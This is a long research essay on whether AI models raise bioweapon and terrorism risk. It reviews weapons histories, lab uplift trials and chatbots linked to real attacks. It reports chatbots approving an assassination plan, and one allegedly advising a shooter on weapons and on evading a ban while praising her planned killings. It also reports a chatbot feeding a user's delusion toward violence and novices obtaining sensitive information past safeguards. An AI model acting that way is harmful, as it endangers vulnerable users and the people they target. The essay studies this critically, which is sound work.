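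The cult did better with chemical weapons. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig explains the difference by saying that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. If he is right, instructions help more with making chemical weapons than biological ones. The community also helped by keeping members working through years of failure. Someone working alone might have given up much earlier.

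Fear of these weapons may also have increased interest in them. Egert quotes Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, as saying that the group's enemies had drawn its attention to biological weapons by repeatedly describing them as easy to make. Asahara, after his own failures, suspected that the Americans had made this claim to trick groups like his into wasting time.

The opposite of Aum is a person with the necessary skill but no group. *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Bergen, 2026), an article for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, describes a probable example. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government researcher with access to secure laboratories, was solely responsible. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and some scientists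 still doubt the FBI's conclusion. If the FBI is right, he learned his skills from colleagues in a legitimate laboratory, and nobody had to persuade him that the attack was right.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks have remained extremely rare. Few of those graduates have the relevant experience, but many people must still have more of the necessary skill than Aum had and no wish to use it in an attack.

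### Breivik and the case for self-teaching

Anders Breivik built his bomb without a teacher or formal scientific training, learning from what he found online and adapting it. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey use his case to argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier.

Brent and McKelvey argue that people without formal expertise have completed complicated technical projects, with Breivik as their main example, and that scientists have managed to document difficult laboratory work in text. They therefore list "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and performing technical procedures, and argue that a language model can describe each of them. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a test case, in which a scientist recovers a live virus, and judged that all three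 gave accurate guidance. In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, they call for better tests of AI models but warn that such tests may already be too late to help much.

Breivik's case is strong evidence that a lone beginner can master a dangerous technical task, but much weaker evidence of how often beginners succeed. If he were the only success among five similarly serious attempts, the success rate would be 20 percent. If there were 500 attempts, it would be 0.2 percent. Nobody knows how many people have tried, because those who give up at home rarely come to anyone's attention.

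He was also unusual in ways that had little to do with information. He had enough money to spend years preparing, rented a farm where he could work unobserved, and kept going without any encouragement. Most people who looked at the same web pages would have lacked at least one of these. The bomb, which was the technically demanding part of his plan, killed eight people. The other 69 died in his gun attack on a youth camp.

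Bleek notes that Breivik's manifesto recommended biological weapons but that no evidence has emerged that he could make one. We don't know whether he ever tried, so we can't count this as a failed attempt. Still, if Danzig is right about the difference between following a recipe and growing living things, the fact that Breivik taught himself to make a bomb is fairly weak evidence of whether someone could teach himself to make a biological weapon.

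Brent and McKelvey's conversations with AI models address biology directly, but they tested only what the models wrote. Teaching someone a procedure by text requires an accurate description, but that may not be enough. Laboratory trials are needed to find out whether beginners can carry out a model's instructions.

### Whether the missing skill can be put into words

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2026 article responds to arguments of this kind, though it doesn't name Brent and McKelvey. She writes that AI-generated instructions can contain critical errors that a beginner wouldn't recognise. Experts could, but they would still have to check the guidance in a laboratory. She adds that even flawless instructions are only explicit information, which doesn't give anyone the skill to carry them out or adjust them to local conditions. She also accuses other analysts of reducing tacit knowledge to tips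 that someone could write down.

Her point about errors has weakened as AI models have made fewer of them, and it will weaken further as they improve. The claim about flawless instructions doesn't depend on how good the models are, but it is nearly true by definition, because if tacit knowledge means whatever words can't convey, no chatbot can convey it. Its practical importance depends on how much of the missing skill can't be put into words. Collins's categories suggest that some of it can be, since relational knowledge goes unspoken only because people haven't thought to mention it or don't want to.

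It is unclear how the visiting scientists helped the local staff at Stepnogorsk. They may have passed on skills that nobody could have described, answered hundreds of ordinary questions that the documents hadn't anticipated, or both. A chatbot is somewhere between a document and a visiting colleague. Unlike a document, it can answer questions, but it couldn't have stood beside the staff and noticed what they were doing wrong, or known the unpublished details of a secret programme.

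Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's other main objection, that an agent is not yet a weapon, is harder to answer. Each later stage requires different expertise and can ruin the results of earlier ones. Anterola and colleagues make a similar objection to existing AI tests. Brent and McKelvey's test case is a single laboratory task. Their framework covers more than laboratory technique, but describing every stage in words is easier than getting all of them to work together.

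### Hard tasks and bad management

Some secret programmes were so badly run that they might have failed at easier tasks too, so their failures are weaker evidence that the task is hard than they seem. Bleek thinks Aum failed as much because of its own bungling as because of the difficulty of biological weapons, and that a later group may be less inept.

Iraq's programme had the same weakness. According to Hymans, it began with a reasonably strong scientific base, but the regime soon replaced the professional scientists with party loyalists. He also questions whether South Africa's programme counts as a failure, since its main task was to develop weapons for assassinations, and death squads used them extensively. The Soviet programme was also badly managed, but it produced weapons in large quantities. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes this to the country's long history of research in the relevant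 sciences. Hymans suggests that the programme's size may have helped, because it let scientists escape some of Moscow's interference.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's article *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), which preceded her book, argues that gathering the right information and expertise doesn't guarantee success, and that bad management is part of the barrier. A secret programme has to hide from inspectors and police, so it tends to choose people for loyalty, divide up the work and move when it fears discovery. All of this makes learning harder. If secrecy nearly always does this damage, we can't assume that the next group will be better managed.

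That defence works better for groups than for individuals. Someone working alone, as Breivik did, doesn't have to test anyone's loyalty or humour a leader. But Breivik also had nobody to share the work or catch his mistakes, which matters more as the number of difficult stages grows.

The histories are also few. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book compares five biological programmes, only one of them run by a group outside government. Bleek counts Aum's attempt and the 2001 letters as the only two known cases in which anyone outside a government programme tried to make and spread biological weapons through the air. Suppose that a group like Aum had a 20 percent chance of success. Five such groups in a row would still all fail about a third of the time, so even five failures would be compatible with a risk that most people would find alarming. (The 20 percent is invented.)

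Small and crude attacks make the record look less reassuring. Egert regrets that the book leaves out the followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, a religious group in Oregon that made about 750 people ill with salmonella in 1984 but killed no one. Their programme was primitive compared with Aum's, but it came much closer to achieving its aims. As with the burglaries that Shover studied, only the ambitious version of the crime required scarce skills.

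Overall, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about the past is the stronger one. Trained people with documents repeatedly failed to make sophisticated biological weapons, and Breivik's bomb doesn't outweigh those failures. Her argument is weaker when she extends it to AI, because nobody in these histories had a tool that could answer questions at any hour and draw on most of the published science. She recommends that researchers observe what working scientists can and can't do with AI before governments regulate it. Brent and McKelvey would add tests of whether a model can guide someone through all the elements of success, including those unrelated to laboratory technique.

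## Controlled trials of what AI models add to novices

Randomised trials can measure how much better people do with an AI model, at least on harmless tasks. The weapons histories have no comparison group, so they can't show how much a model would have helped the people in them. In a trial, researchers recruit volunteers, randomly choose who may use the model, give everyone the same work and compare the results. The two groups are alike on average at the start, so a large difference at the end is probably due to the model.

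### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest such trial of laboratory work in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The trial held 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff taught the participants how to work safely and how to use a language model, but otherwise gave them only goals, an inventory and a fully equipped laboratory.

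Three of the five tasks, which Hong and colleagues call the core, model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a low-risk virus in place of a dangerous one. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference of one person could easily be chance. Most of the separate tasks leaned the other way, as Active Site's rounded figures show:

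| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but excluding dropouts weakens the randomization. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

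Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If, for illustration, 20 percent of people would succeed unaided, the central estimate implies that about 28 percent would succeed with AI, though anything from 15 to 52 percent would fit the data. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold effect, but not against a twofold one. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

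The result still surprised people who study the subject. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12 percent completion with the internet and 27 percent with AI added. Forecasters overestimated both what novices could do without AI and how much AI would help them.

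Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach some laboratory skills better than text does. But YouTube's lead may be smaller than it looks, because the internet group had no AI to rate and the AI group divided its time among several models. Other evidence that AI disappointed users is stronger. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used AI more were also no better at growing cells.

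### Wrong advice and unpractised hands

Some commentators thought the trial confirmed that a lack of tacit knowledge stops novices. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reached a different conclusion after researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and from RAND read the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at the DNA task because its first step, working out on a computer which materials and method to use, takes no manual skill.

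Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many had requested several options, and according to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did (41 percent). If the other 31 had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate in the hands-on work, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32 percent of the whole AI group, compared with 18 percent of the internet group.

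The 32 percent figure is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Even so, the reanalysis shows that much of what looked like a lack of practical skill was a lack of explicit knowledge. The models often gave wrong advice that novices couldn't recognize as wrong.

The trial also offers some direct evidence that beginners can learn practical skills alone. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it with neither a mentor nor AI. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people can learn basic laboratory techniques within weeks, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years and usually a mentor. They believe the simplest routes to biological harm need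 only the basic techniques. As evidence that many people have these skills, they cite university graduates and the thousands of students who enter an annual bioengineering competition. Most of those students had teachers and teammates, though, so they are stronger evidence that people can learn the skills quickly with help than that someone can learn them alone.

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory found a bigger advantage for AI, but with only ten people. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked staff with no laboratory experience to spend three days getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with AI completed every stage at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three with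 only the internet, and tests found the protein in samples from three people in the AI group and two in the internet group. In groups of five, one person changes the result by 20 percentage points, and the researchers don't claim to have shown an effect.

### Tests on a computer

Trials of written work have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy and worked through many questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and most did one longer task, either with AI or without it.

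In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and a little over 17 percent with it, or about three and a half times as high. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts without it. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this doesn't mean AI turned the novices into experts.

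AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, a long virology problem for which the researchers had given both groups the key published paper. AI may have been most useful for finding the right source, and so added little once participants had it. But some models refused to help with this problem, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the exception is weak evidence.

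Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of the people with AI had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. They used an AI model to classify what participants wrote and counted everyone who gave no sign of difficulty, which would include anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives similar figures. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. Assessors scored the plans on paper and tested a selection in a laboratory to check the scoring.

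### Why written and physical tasks give different answers

Converting all the results to the same scale narrows the gap but does not close it. AISI and Zhang and colleagues report odds ratios, whereas the 1.42 from the laboratory trial is a ratio of success rates. The cell-culture result, for example, is 1.25 as a ratio of success rates but about 1.8 as an odds ratio.

A more important reason is that the AI model can do most of a written task itself. A novice who copies out a good answer scores as well as one who understands it. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices using them. On one test of laboratory knowledge, AI alone scored 60.5 percent and novices with AI scored 42.2 percent. In a laboratory, a person has to carry out the advice, and a mistake that would lose one mark on a written test can ruin a week's work.

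Test questions also differ from the questions novices ask. Experts write most test questions and include the technical terms and details that a model needs. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter. A model also can't see the room unless somebody shows it. When Romero-Severson and colleagues tried out a version of ChatGPT that could take video and speech, it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The version they used in the pilot itself seemed to have overcome this problem, though people complained that its answers were too long.

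A trial of hacking found a similar pattern with no laboratory involved, so physical work can't be the whole explanation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, reports a trial in which 157 people attempted simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. AI made no statistically significant difference to how many completed a whole attack, and almost nobody finished the harder ones with or without it. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for people with technical backgrounds.

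Novices seem to fail at long tasks both on computers and in the laboratory, because they have to get every stage right. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them, but no more of its members completed the core tasks than in the group without AI.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI has also said novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI in its own unpublished studies. This need not contradict the Active Site result, because novices in that trial succeeded at hard tasks both with and without AI, and only comparing the two success rates can show uplift.

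### Motivation provided and mentors removed

The trials measure little besides ability, which is only one factor in the multiplicative model. Researchers recruited participants to the Active Site laboratory through advertisements and gave them a goal. Participants did not need to be willing to hurt anyone. Hourly pay and a completion bonus kept them attending, and 128 of the 153 came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Righetti estimates that would-be attackers give up much more readily.

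Hong and colleagues also gave participants a laboratory. A real attacker would have to find premises, equipment and materials without attracting attention, and then combine the separate stages. The trial left all of this out, and the researchers warn against concluding that participants could have set up a laboratory or run a complete project by themselves.

The researchers also removed anyone who might have acted as a mentor. Participants worked independently, with email and messaging blocked, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. These rules help isolate the effect of AI, but they left the internet group more cut off than many real beginners, who can describe a problem on a forum and wait for an answer. The trial overstates what AI adds in practice if people on a forum would have solved some of the problems that AI solved, and understates it if a friend who was good at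 prompting could have got more out of the models. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes in a piece for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what AI adds.

The trials therefore can't compare the effects of knowledge and community. A large effect of AI would have shown that paid volunteers lack knowledge. The small effect doesn't show that a lack of community holds anyone back, because nobody in either group had a community and everyone had a reason to continue.

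Aguirre and colleagues found a hint that AI affects persistence. Novices gained most on the first questions of each simulated attack, and the researchers think AI gave them some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. If so, a chatbot may partly substitute for an encouraging companion. But these participants were also volunteers in a study, and someone who persists for an afternoon might not persist for a year.

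### Adding a mentor to the trial

A better trial would give some novices an AI model, some a human mentor, some both and some neither. Everyone would have the internet and the same harmless tasks. The mentor would be an experienced laboratory worker who visits for a fixed number of hours a week, watches, corrects and encourages, but never does the work. Suppose that these shares of each group completed the tasks (all the figures are invented):

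| | No AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| No mentor | 10% | 20% |
| Mentor | 40% | 45% |

In the top row, AI adds 10 percentage points for people working alone. In the left-hand column, a mentor adds 30 for people without AI. For these tasks, then, lacking a mentor would limit people more than lacking a chatbot. The existing trials can't be used to make that comparison.

The bottom row shows whether AI and a mentor replace or reinforce each other. Here AI adds 5 points for people with a mentor and 10 for people without one, so it would be acting partly as a substitute for a mentor and would matter most to isolated people. If the bottom right-hand figure were 70 percent, AI would add 30 points for people with a mentor. People would then need a mentor to get the most out of AI, and the main worry would be groups that already have one.

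Researchers would have to decide beforehand whether to compare differences or ratios, because the two can give different answers. In the second version, AI doubles the success rate of people working alone and multiplies the rate of people with a mentor by only 1.75, but it adds three times as many successes among people with a mentor. Extra successes per hundred people is the better measure here because it is closer to the number of additional harms.

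A mentor provides both instruction and company. A fifth group could separate the two by giving each novice a companion who knows nothing about biology but takes an interest in the work. The trial should also let people give up without losing money, for example by paying them in full at the start, so that it measures persistence as well as ability. No ethical trial could give participants friends who approve of killing, so the effect of such friends on willingness to kill would remain untested.

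The Los Alamos pilot came closest to including a mentor, because an expert briefly helped people in both groups who got stuck. Between the first and second attempts, the number who had completed every stage rose from one to three in the group without AI and from three to four in the group with it. This is consistent with human help partly replacing AI, but practice could also explain it, and the numbers are tiny.

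The proposed trial would be expensive because detecting whether a mentor changes AI's effect takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size in a simple two-group trial. Righetti puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, though he says most of that was a fixed cost. Choosing tasks that about half of novices can complete, such as cell culture, would help by producing enough successes in every group to compare.

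### Novices and people with some training

A common objection to this research is that it studies the wrong people. Someone with a biology degree can ask a precise question, notice a bad answer and perhaps use a laboratory without raising suspicion. The head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme had scientific training, and so did Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices do. They may also gain sooner, in which case waiting for novices to succeed in a trial would give a late warning.

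The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are 100 determined novices for every determined biology graduate, and that AI doubles everyone's chance of success, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent for novices and from 5 to 10 percent for the graduate. AI would then add 0.1 expected successes among the 100 novices and 0.05 for the graduate. But if the novices started at 0.01 percent, AI would add only 0.01 among them, a fifth of what it adds for the graduate. The argument therefore depends on novices' chance of success without help, which nobody has measured for a complete biological attack.

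The trials don't show whether novices or more experienced people gain more from AI. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect on cell culture depended on previous experience in biology, but they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant practice. Novices seemed to gain more than technical people in the hacking trial, but the estimates were too uncertain to confirm this. Zhang and colleagues tested experts, but only without AI. Trials with experts are harder to run because experts are scarce and differ more from one another. Righetti adds that success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. Active Site suggests extending its method to people such as doctoral students.

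People with a biology degree but little laboratory experience fall between complete beginners and professors. They outnumber specialists, and they would probably catch some of the wrong advice that misled novices in 2025. A trial with this group would be more informative about the risk than another trial with either beginners or professors.

### Models released in 2026

AI companies released four new frontier models during the Active Site trial, according to Righetti, who proposes running such trials about every six months. Participants in that trial mostly used models released before July 2025, and those in the hacking trial used nothing newer than the leading systems of autumn 2025. The real beginners who broke into companies in 2026 had AI agents do the work, so the hacking trial is already a poor guide to what a novice can do. The 2025 laboratory results may be less outdated, because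 a person still has to do most laboratory work by hand.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial with newer models, in which novices used either Beam, the company's own model, or Kimi K3, a competitor, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The comparison suited Reflection's question, which was whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models that people could already use. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but it also cites the small number of participants and one extreme score, which are reasons to call the trial inconclusive. Comparing two AI models can't by itself show how much either helps beyond what the internet already offers, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says that its own laboratory trials, for more capable models, are at an early stage.

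The 2025 transcripts give a more specific reason to expect larger effects. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that led participants to start lab work with the wrong materials, and that they handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably find more uplift on the DNA task. Many participants might still fail, because 17 of the 29 people who had made the right choices in 2025 didn't complete the task.

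## Chatbots in real attacks and as companions

Like a community, a chatbot can encourage someone to commit a crime, justify it, advise him and keep him company, but it is harder to tell whether its messages affect people as a friend's words would. In the five best-known attacks involving chatbots, the programs supplied different things, and some of the attackers also had human help:

| Attack | What the chatbot supplied | Other people involved |
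|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, 2021 | Approval and company, but also a reason to stop | None known |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Information, not shown to have mattered | None known |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Information | A man with similar beliefs, who allegedly sent materials |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 | Help with planning over six months | None reported |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Information, approval and planning help, according to a lawsuit | A woman whom prosecutors have charged with conspiracy |

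### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

Police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he had come to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a chatbot girlfriend he had created on the companion app Replika, according to ICCT's *The Radicalization (and Counter-radicalization) Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. The chatbot replied "That's very wise" when he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and said he would succeed when he asked about his chances.

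On their own, those messages suggest that a chatbot talked a lonely teenager into an attempted murder. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), comes close to this view. It says his conversations turned a personal fantasy into a belief that killing the Queen was a moral act.

The court record contradicts this. In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), the judge found that Chail had thought of killing the Queen earlier in 2021. Chail said he mainly wanted to avenge the 1919 massacre of Indians by British troops at Amritsar. That spring he applied for military and police jobs, some of them to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December.

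The chatbot therefore supplied neither the idea nor the weapon, but it may have helped him go through with the plan. Two psychiatrists disagreed about his diagnosis, but one thought that his loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts made him especially vulnerable to the program's encouragement, and the other thought it might have reinforced his intentions. Chail also said that the prospect of joining Sarai after death was quite a big motivation.

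Sarai's messages also gave Chail a reason to stop. On 11 December, when he wrote that he would probably die, the program replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and gave himself up because of it. He had an interest in saying he had changed his mind, but Hilliard accepted his account. Unlike a human recruiter, the program seems to have had no consistent aim, and on different days it approved of the killing and told him to live.

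Chail belonged to no extremist group, though he identified with the Sith, the villains of the *Star Wars* films. His twin sister had left for university, his grandmother had died, and he wrote that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai. Since childhood he had also seen or imagined four companions, three men and a woman, who he said encouraged him. He came to believe that the woman and Sarai were the same. The chatbot therefore partly took over a role that his imagination already filled, and nobody can say whether he would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot.

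### Three attacks in 2025

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a decorated American Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel just before it exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT while preparing. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet and warned him against harmful or illegal acts. Nobody has shown that he learned anything from it that he couldn't have found with a search engine. The FBI found no link to a terrorist organisation.

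In May that year, Guy Bartkus died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four people. He believed that people should not have children. Varga (2026) reports in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* that Bartkus had used a chatbot to research explosives. But prosecutors charged another man, Daniel Park, who shared his views. They said Park had sent Bartkus chemicals and stayed at his home for about two weeks a few months before the attack. Park died in custody before a trial could test the allegations. If they are true, Bartkus got information from the chatbot and materials from Park, whom the chatbot could not have replaced.

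Three days after the Palm Springs bombing, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, stabbed three pupils at his school. According to Varga, the boy used ChatGPT as a planning aid over six months. This gave him longer and more varied help than a few searches would, but a stabbing requires little technical knowledge, and it is unclear what he would have done differently without ChatGPT. Varga mentions no group that encouraged him, but there may have been one.

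*Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) adds a foiled plot in Singapore and an attempted knife attack on Israeli police. Allen writes that the attackers in all of these cases used AI for planning. As of December 2025, he considered Chail's the only confirmed case in which a chatbot had helped to radicalise someone, although a case before the French courts appeared to be another. Chail had chosen his target and bought his weapon before he opened the app, so even in his case the chatbot reinforced an existing plan.

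### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, wounded 27 people and killed herself.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) soon reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months before the shooting without telling the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to a Canadian minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. They closed the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral.

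Several OpenAI employees disagreed and urged senior leaders to alert the police, according to The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*, which summarises reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. Some of them thought her messages showed an intention to commit real violence. The company therefore knew that she was describing gun violence and that employees whose job was to judge such cases were worried. It apparently did not know that she had another account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary writes that the company found the second account only after her name became public.

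By then OpenAI had loosened its criteria, and O'Leary writes that it would now refer the June 2025 account to the police. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised in April. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that British Columbia's government sued the company in September, asserting that a single call to the police could have prevented the attack. A call might have prevented it, but only if officers had found enough reason to act on a teenager's messages eight months before she killed anyone.

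On 8 December 2026, the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint that quotes her chat logs. According to the complaint, as summarised in the Associated Press story *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (ABC News, 2026), ChatGPT engaged with her fantasies of mass violence for more than a year. It advised her on weapons and, after the ban, on avoiding another ban. It also wrote a mock news report and an encyclopedia entry based on her wish to kill, and told her that she would be "infamous" and "worshipped" if she killed a certain number of people. At her repeated request, it wrote stories in which she carried out shootings, according to *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

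The plaintiffs chose these extracts, and a fuller record might include refusals or attempts to dissuade her. But if the quotations are accurate, ChatGPT gave her approval, advice and company, as a bad companion would, and helped her imagine the fame she wanted. Among known cases, this one comes closest to a chatbot providing what a community would.

Van Rootselaar also seems to have had a human companion. American prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington State with conspiracy, alleging that she chatted with Van Rootselaar for months, gave her advice and agreed not to call the police, even after learning of the first two killings. The case therefore can't show that a chatbot is enough by itself, but it may show that a person and a chatbot can encourage the same attacker at the same time.

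### A case that may have begun with the chatbot

A lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, alleges that a chatbot gave him the idea of violence. The New Republic describes the case in an opinion piece from June 2026. Gavalas started using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for travel plans and help with writing. After he switched to its voice mode, the program told him it was sentient and in love with him, and convinced him that federal agents were watching him. In late September it sent him to Miami's airport to destroy a truck supposedly carrying a humanoid robot, along with any witnesses. No truck came, and he later took his own life. Google replied that the conversations were part of a long role-play and that its models are "not perfect".

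If the family's account is right, a chatbot gave a motive, a target and a sense of mission to a man who had shown no interest in violence. That goes well beyond what the chatbot did in Chail's case. But the account comes from one side of a lawsuit, and Gavalas's beliefs look more like a delusion than an ideology he could have shared with anyone. The lawsuit calls his trip an attempted mass-casualty attack, although he left without hurting anyone and nobody knows what he would have done if a truck had arrived.

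### Radicalisation without a recruiter

Varga argues that counterterrorism officials are looking for the wrong thing. They watch for extremists who use AI as a tool, but an ordinary chatbot might shape a person's grievances even if no extremist is involved and the program works as its makers intended. He proposes five ways this could happen:

1. Companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards agreement, so a user with a grievance tends to get confirmation instead of an argument.
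2. Users become attached to a program that remembers what they confide and responds warmly.
3. Each conversation starts from where the last one ended, so extreme remarks gradually come to seem normal.
4. Nobody else sees the conversations.
5. The user feels that he worked out the resulting beliefs himself, which makes it hard for anyone to turn him against their source.

Varga developed a product that monitors people's conversations with AI, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. He says that parts of his list extend existing ideas about radicalisation and haven't been documented directly. The first item has the best support. Dukić and colleagues cite an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT agreed with users ten times as often as it criticised what they said. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew one version of a model because it was too agreeable. ICCT connects the second item with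 the "ELIZA effect", the tendency to attribute understanding and feelings to a computer program, which is named after a 1960s chatbot far simpler than Replika.

The fourth item may matter most, because most of the lone actors whom Gill, Horgan and Deckert studied had told family or friends about their violent intentions. Each of those conversations gave somebody a chance to object or call the police. If someone confides only in a chatbot, only the company that runs it has that chance. Hamid and Ariza also found that companions in a group tend to get plotters caught, so a chatbot could offer some of a group's encouragement with less risk of getting caught.

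Still, people in distress sometimes turn to both a chatbot and a friend. Chail sent his sister and about thirty other people a video announcing his plan, though only minutes before he surrendered.

### How ten chatbots answered

The ISD tests by Dukić and colleagues, published in July 2026, examined what chatbots say to someone who is becoming an extremist. Two analysts talked with ten systems about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. For each subject, they played a user in three phases: curious and aggrieved, already holding extremist beliefs, and wanting to act on those beliefs. Each of the 180 conversations had ten prompts, beginning with two standard ones. Both analysts scored all 1,800 answers from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

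| System | Type | Average risk | Answers scored 4 or 5, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini | General | 1.9 | 14 |
| Llama (Meta AI) | General | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | General | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | General | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok | General | 1.3 | 2 |
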